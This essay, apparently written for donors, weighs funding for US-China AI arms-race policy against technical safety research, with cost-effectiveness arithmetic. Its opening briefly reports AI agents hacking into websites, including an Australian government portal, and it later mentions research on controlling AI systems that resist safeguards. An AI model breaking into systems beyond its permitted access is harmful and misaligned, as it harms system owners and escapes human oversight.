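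The summer's accidents explain the timing of Amodei's September appeal better than his worry about catastrophic risk, which he had held for years. OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, and both companies had paused some of their training. Self-interest is also a plausible explanation, because a company that has to slow down loses less if its competitors slow down too. Years of safety research and advocacy may have shaped what Amodei asked for, but it's hard to attribute the timing to a particular policy project.

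There is little sign that these appeals influenced the White House. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed at that meeting that their countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews quotes both governments' announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The announcements are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government writes "AI".

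The incidents are a good explanation for the channel. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, a scenario that may have seemed hypothetical before the summer, Washington would need a quick way to assure Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

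The incidents explain the dialogue less well. Both announcements call the November meeting the "next" exchange, which suggests some talks had already begun. The leaders also had their own reasons to talk. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told the paper that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable with talks. Beijing wants to stop Washington from tightening its chip controls, and good relations with Trump may be its best hope, as one economist argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

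The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced an agreement about military AI, saying that neither country would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

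The leaders discussed AI in November but announced no major breakthrough. According to the Chinese account of the summit, the two sides would cooperate more on AI. It isn't clear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue, or whether the two sides compared testing methods. Comparing methods might have been more useful to safety researchers than the military pledge.

The pledge resembles the treaties that Scoville called easy. No general is known to want a machine that starts a major war on its own, so both governments gave up something they probably didn't plan to do. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. The pledge could still be useful, as the Outer Space Treaty was, if it discourages people from proposing such systems. But "major" is open to interpretation, and Bessent described no way of checking compliance.

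Policy experts may have had some influence on the Shenzhen pledge. Scientists from both countries had been discussing human control of AI for years, and both governments now use similar language. That is weak evidence, because human control is an obvious thing to ask for and officials could have thought of it themselves. Adler traced the idea behind the ABM Treaty from the people who developed it, through the American government, to the Soviet Union and into the treaty's text. Crediting a Track 2 dialogue with the Shenzhen pledge would require similar evidence, such as a briefing paper that officials used or a participant who helped to draft the wording.

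Neither country has accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that China was probably many years behind in chips. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader this confident would refuse to share technology in return for restraint. Trump's confidence may therefore make him more willing to talk but less willing to give anything up in a bargain. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

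If he is right, a grant that aims at a treaty soon will probably fail, unless another crisis changes what the leaders want. A grant to make the incident channel work is more likely to succeed, because both governments have already asked for the channel and much of it may still be undecided. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the line. A stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent and a market crash might all count. Officials who disagree about the definition during an emergency could lose hours they need. The experts who spent years agreeing on a glossary are well placed to help them settle it beforehand.

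## Why the effect of one more grant is hard to measure

Suppose a donor pays for those experts to help define an "incident", and years later the channel keeps a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis. To know whether the grant prevented the crisis, someone would have to know what the officials would have written without the experts. A donor who pays for a new training method has a similar problem. Researchers can measure how much the method improves a model's test scores, but they can't observe a disaster that didn't happen, and an AI company might have found the method on its own a few months later.

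### Who gets credit for a policy success

In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compare two American campaigns that had years of preparation and plenty of money. Health care reform became law in 2010, while a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been mostly luck. Anyone judging by results would have concluded that the health campaigners were much better at their jobs.

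Many groups also contributed to the health law, including academics who studied costs and organisers whose main interest was not health care. If three groups each claim that a law would have failed without them, all three may be right, and a funder who adds up their claims counts the same law three times. Alternatively, any two of the groups may have been enough to pass the law, so that removing one would have changed nothing even though the law would have failed if all three were removed.

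Interim results don't help much. Teles and Schmitt point out that a cause can make no progress for decades and then advance suddenly, and that an early victory can rouse the opposition. Tactics also lose their effect as opponents learn. For example, flooding Congress with phone calls was effective until everyone did it. In arms-race policy, the opponents may include a foreign government, which can respond to a policy success by changing its plans.

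Large successes are so rare that a donor may learn very little from even a long record of grants. Suppose each grant has a 2% chance of helping to bring about an important agreement. After twenty grants, the donor has a 67% chance of having seen no success. If each grant had only a 1% chance, that figure would be 82%. Twenty failures in a row are therefore weak evidence about whether the donor's grants have a 2% or a 1% chance of success.

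Some successes are also secret, because an adviser who publicly takes credit for changing an official's mind may not get another meeting. When Muehlhauser credited progress on AI risk to people working behind the scenes, outsiders had no way to check. Failures can be just as hard to see. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026, mentions grantmakers who regret funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, but it doesn't name the grants.

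### What a safety result is worth

Technical research produces more that can be counted than policy work does, such as papers, citations and gains on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. But it is hard to tell from those numbers how much the research affects catastrophic risk.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for risks researchers already understood, while only two tested for behaviour nobody had foreseen. About 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones.

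A pass rate can mislead even about ordinary harms. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity. Yu and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by multiplying the share of such requests it accepts by how often real users make them. For self-harm that is 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one query in 90,000. For hate and toxicity it is 0.049 × 0.0014, or about one in 15,000. The refusal rates are similar, but by this estimate the model gives harmful answers about hate or toxicity six times as often as about self-harm.

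Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a future system will get the chance to cause a catastrophe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers have to show what a system *cannot* be made to do, even by someone trying hard. They therefore learn less from a score of 99.9% than from the 0.1% of cases in which the system failed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that this difficulty may also make safety harder to speed up than capabilities (what AI systems can do).

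Some of the gains that researchers measure have little to do with safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 tests of reasoning and knowledge into one capability score for each of more than twenty chat models, then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on common safety tests. For MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers suit human preferences, the correlation was 0.79. That is higher than the average correlation among the capability tests themselves, which was about 0.68. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a bigger model, and a grant that appeared to raise the score might have changed nothing.

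Those models are now very old, so the exact correlations no longer matter much. But a researcher who claims credit for a better score still has to rule out that the model just became more capable. Sometimes that's possible. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends also measuring a method's effect on general capabilities, and cites work on anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs) that improved safety with almost no effect on general capabilities.

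The effect of a grant also depends on whether AI companies would have done the research anyway. Berger and Oehlsen think firms have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in safety, which leaves a lot for donors to do. But this varies by topic. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and identified three areas that they didn't expect companies to pursue. These were "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait in order to study it), safety when many AI systems interact, and systems designed to be safe from the start. If the 2024 list still holds, a grant in one of these areas is less likely to duplicate company work.

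Universities won't necessarily fill the gaps that companies leave. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes uses of AI such as persuasion and misinformation.

Technical research can also do harm. A method that makes AI more useful may bring dangerous systems sooner. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the separate problem that techniques for precisely controlling an AI system's behaviour could also help someone with bad aims. Whether they do is an empirical question that depends on who uses them.

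The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious companies act on it. If acting on it slows the cautious companies down, the reckless ones could take the lead. This argument is speculative, as are most arguments that policy work backfires. The regrets that 80,000 Hours collected from grantmakers also include low-quality research that discredited a promising approach.

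### The next dollar and the average dollar

Even a donor who knew how much good past grants had done in total would know only their average effect. If returns diminish, the next grant will do less good than that average.

Studies of ordinary science give an idea of how much less additional funding achieves. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* examined successful researchers at a top American research institution. Researchers with 10% more total funding published about 3.3% more papers, so an extra dollar bought roughly a third as many papers as the average dollar. The papers' average quality was also about 1% lower. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) reached the conclusion stated in its title. So Redwood Research's early successes are evidence that its first grants were good, but they don't show that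 the next $70 million will do as much good per dollar.

The effect of a grant also depends on what would happen without it. Cotton-Barratt points out that other people will probably do most research later if nobody does it now, so a grant mainly brings the results forward. In his example of medical research, he assumes that funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, or 0.6 months a year. If returns are logarithmic, each 3% increase in the total resources ever spent is worth 0.6 months of healthy life. To value a grant, he would compare progress at each future date with and without it.

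Timing matters more in AI because there may be a deadline. If dangerous systems arrive in three years, a grant that brings a safety method forward from year four to year two could be very valuable. Bringing it forward from year two to year one may be worth little, and from year six to year four may be worth nothing. The same applies to an inspection scheme that has to be ready before a crisis. Since nobody knows the deadline, two evaluators who agree on what a grant will produce can still disagree about its value.

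### When people are scarcer than money

An extra dollar does little if nobody has time to spend it well. In 2026 several large funders told 80,000 Hours that staff shortages limited how much they could give. Muehlhauser said a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year. In his forum post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he extended the application deadline for these jobs to 24 May because too few people had applied.

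In mid-2026 Manifund estimated that Coefficient Giving had 70 staff working on AI safety, or about one for every $14 million it expected to give that year. The staff shortage isn't new. When Open Philanthropy first invited proposals on AI governance, it warned that it might have to stop taking them if its staff couldn't keep up.

Most of this evidence comes from people trying to recruit grantmakers, and the guide discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder. The limit also isn't rigid, since Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants were still growing fast. But the claim is plausible, because a foundation can always give more to a group it knows, while finding a good new group takes time.

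If large funds are short of staff time, a donor who adds money to one may achieve very little until someone there has time to use it. A donor who finds and assesses a project personally avoids this delay. Often the benefit is speed, because the large funder would have paid for the same project a year later. Sometimes speed decides whether a project exists. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI lab to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought they would probably have gone elsewhere if the grant had taken longer.

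Independent donors risk adverse selection. A project may still be looking for money because several better-informed funders have rejected it.

Founders and experienced staff are also scarce, so a grant may only move someone from one job to another. If an engineer does 8 units of good a year at a technical safety lab and would do 10 on a verification project, a grant that pays for the move adds 2 units a year, plus whatever a replacement at the lab contributes. According to a footnote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, grantmakers can ease the shortage of founders by spending more time searching for them.

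A shortage of grantmakers probably hurts policy work more than technical research. Assessing a $1 million grant to a think tank may take as long as assessing a $30 million grant to a laboratory, so a busy funder that wants to give its money away will prefer the laboratory. Good small policy projects could then go unfunded even though the funder thinks highly of policy work. A donor with time to assess these projects might do an unusual amount of good.

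### A worked comparison

Suppose that technical research and arms-race policy are equally important, that returns in both are logarithmic, and that the world spends $1,000 million a year on technical research and $50 million on arms-race policy. These figures are invented, and the real policy figure is uncertain. The good an extra dollar does is then proportional to the field's tractability divided by its existing spending. If the two fields are equally tractable, an extra dollar does twenty times as much good in policy. It does more good in policy as long as policy is more than one-twentieth as tractable as technical research.

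The threshold depends on the spending estimates. If AI companies spend another $1 billion on technical safety, that field doubles in size and the threshold falls to one-fortieth. If instead a broader definition of arms-race policy brings its spending to $500 million, the threshold rises to one-half.

Suppose a policy grant has a 60% chance of doing some amount of good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected value is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times what it would be if the grant were certain to do that good.

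| Case | Technical spending | Policy spending | Policy wins if its tractability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000m | $50m | 1/20 of technical's |
| Company research counts too | $2,000m | $50m | 1/40 |
| Broader definition of policy work | $1,000m | $500m | 1/2 |
| 40% chance that policy does equal harm | $1,000m | $50m | 1/4 |
| Broader definition and 40% chance of harm | $1,000m | $500m | 2.5 times technical's |

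Better information about company budgets would therefore matter less than agreement on what counts as arms-race policy. The chance that a grant does harm matters most as it approaches 50%. At 45%, only a tenth of the grant's value is left, and at 50% none is left, however neglected the field is. The value of technical research should also be reduced for possible harm. If it has a 20% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, it keeps 60% of its value, and the 1/4 in the table falls to about 1/7.

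But the table gives only the tractability that policy needs, and its actual tractability is even harder to estimate. In Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem, tractability is proportional to the chance of success. Suppose technical research has a 50% chance of success and the fields are otherwise alike. At the starting point in the table, policy then needs a chance of at least 2.5%. This means a donor should fund policy if they estimate its chance at 3% but technical research if they estimate it at 2%, and no evidence about treaties or dialogues is good enough to tell 2% from 3%.

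The shape of the returns curve is also uncertain. Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns for a field with many separate problems, such as a science or lobbying for a range of related policies. He assumes that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that no single success outweighs the rest. Arms-race policy may not fit the second assumption, since one agreement between Washington and Beijing could matter more than everything else the field achieves. For such cases he suggests using his model of a single problem, which also gives roughly logarithmic returns in expectation.

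Returns may diminish more slowly in very young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature sciences but returns closer to the square root of total effort in new ones. If policy work and technical research both followed the same square-root curve, an extra dollar in policy would be worth √(1,000/50), or about 4.5, times as much as one in technical research, instead of 20 times. A 40% chance of harm would then be enough to put policy behind.

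### What surveys and retrospectives can show

Funders can't wait for these numbers, so they use other methods, such as asking experts, as the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security did. Experts can draw on information they can't publish, but they may favour the work they do themselves, and nobody knows how accurate their past judgments about grants have been.

Surveys can collect forecasts as well as rankings. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites one in which experts and successful forecasters estimated how the risk of a human-caused epidemic would change if AI matched top virologists on certain tests. They expected the annual risk to rise fivefold by 2028. Researchers could similarly ask experts for the chance of an American-Chinese agreement by 2030 with and without another $10 million for verification research. The answers would show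 how much experts disagree, but only one of each expert's two estimates could be tested, because the grant will either be made or not.

Funders also review their past grants. Coefficient Giving lists successes that include Cybench, which AI developers and government institutes use to test models for hacking ability, and Redwood Research's work on controlling AI systems that resist their safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute now does similar work. Other people therefore found the results useful, but the list includes neither failures nor estimates of how much any grant reduced the risk of catastrophe.

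The organisers of MATS, a training programme on the list, report that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Many of them would presumably have done so anyway, since they chose to apply. A better test would compare the lowest-ranked applicants it accepted with the highest-ranked ones it turned down. Policy fellowships could run the same test.

In its retrospective, Coefficient Giving admits that it was too slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more productive. If that view is right, technical research may have become more tractable while it was becoming more crowded, so its larger budget is a weaker reason to move money away from it.

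### Tracing how a change happened

Process tracing examines a single outcome in detail. The evaluator writes down every step by which a grant could have led to it, then looks for evidence of each step and for other explanations. INCLUDE, a platform for research on development policy, recommends a similar approach for advocacy. It advises evaluators to identify how attitudes, behaviour or policy changed, and warns that the process may not be linear. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (2014) uses a related method to evaluate a business advocacy programme in Tanzania and concludes that evaluators can usefully assess both how advocates work and what they achieve.

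For the incident channel, an evaluator could compare drafts of the definition and interview the officials who wrote them. An unusual phrase that appeared first in the experts' glossary and later in the official text would be strong evidence of the experts' influence. Adler's history of the ABM Treaty uses much the same method, but relies on records that may not be public for a recent agreement.

Evaluators could also trace the effects of technical research by looking for records of a company delaying a release or changing its training because of a particular finding. Few people outside the companies can see those records, so confidentiality is a problem in evaluating both technical research and policy work.

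Tracing can show that a project contributed to an outcome, but not what another grant would add. Funders also tend to study their successes. Teles and Schmitt think evaluating a single advocacy project is almost impossible. They would instead judge a whole portfolio over as long a period as possible, and organisations by how well they adapt. This is sensible advice for choosing between two advocacy groups, but it doesn't help much in choosing between an advocacy group and a laboratory. People who expect transformative AI within a few years also can't wait for a long record.

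### Putting numbers on grants

According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly judge grants by rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They use calculations for narrower questions, such as whether a bill will get through Congress. Explicit cost-effectiveness estimates are common in global health, where the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes detailed ones. Coefficient Giving aims for each dollar of its health and wellbeing grants to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, but it doesn't apply that bar to AI safety.

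*GiveWell for AI Safety* tries to estimate what marginal donations to AI safety nonprofits achieve. Its author spent about 20 hours on the estimate and warned that the conclusions might be quite different after 100 hours. Such an estimate is mainly useful for finding out which assumption the answer depends on.

The best-known number in this area is Coefficient Giving's. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities that it believed were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Good Ventures is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Four reasons accompany the claim, but no calculation:

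- Good Ventures chooses not to fund some excellent projects, including some conservative groups that work on AI policy.
- Policy groups need varied donors, because who funds them affects whom they can influence.
- Good Ventures provides so much of the field's money that other donors can correct its blind spots.
- The whole field is small for the size of the risks, with about a twentieth of the philanthropic money that goes to climate.

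The need for varied donors is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Many groups want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can release about a dollar from Good Ventures. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar elsewhere, so the donor's effect is less than doubled. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 in Good Ventures' marginal grant and v in the policy group. The outside donor's dollar adds v directly and raises the value of Good Ventures' dollar from 1 to v, so the total gain is v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1. If the group is only as good as the marginal grant, the gain is 1 and the match adds nothing. A gain of 2 requires v to be 1.5, and a gain of 5 requires v to be 3. The multiple therefore still depends on someone's judgment that the group is better than what Good Ventures would otherwise fund.

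Coefficient Giving is well placed to make that judgment because it sees more proposals than anyone else, but it was also trying to attract donors. Its claim compares two sources of money, not two kinds of work, so it isn't evidence that policy work is a better use of money than technical research. It does suggest that outside donors should look harder at policy than Coefficient Giving's own staff need to, because who funds a group matters much more if it lobbies ministers than if it trains models. A European group might be more welcome in Brussels with European money, and a dialogue between American and Chinese experts might be easier to trust if it didn't depend on a single American foundation.
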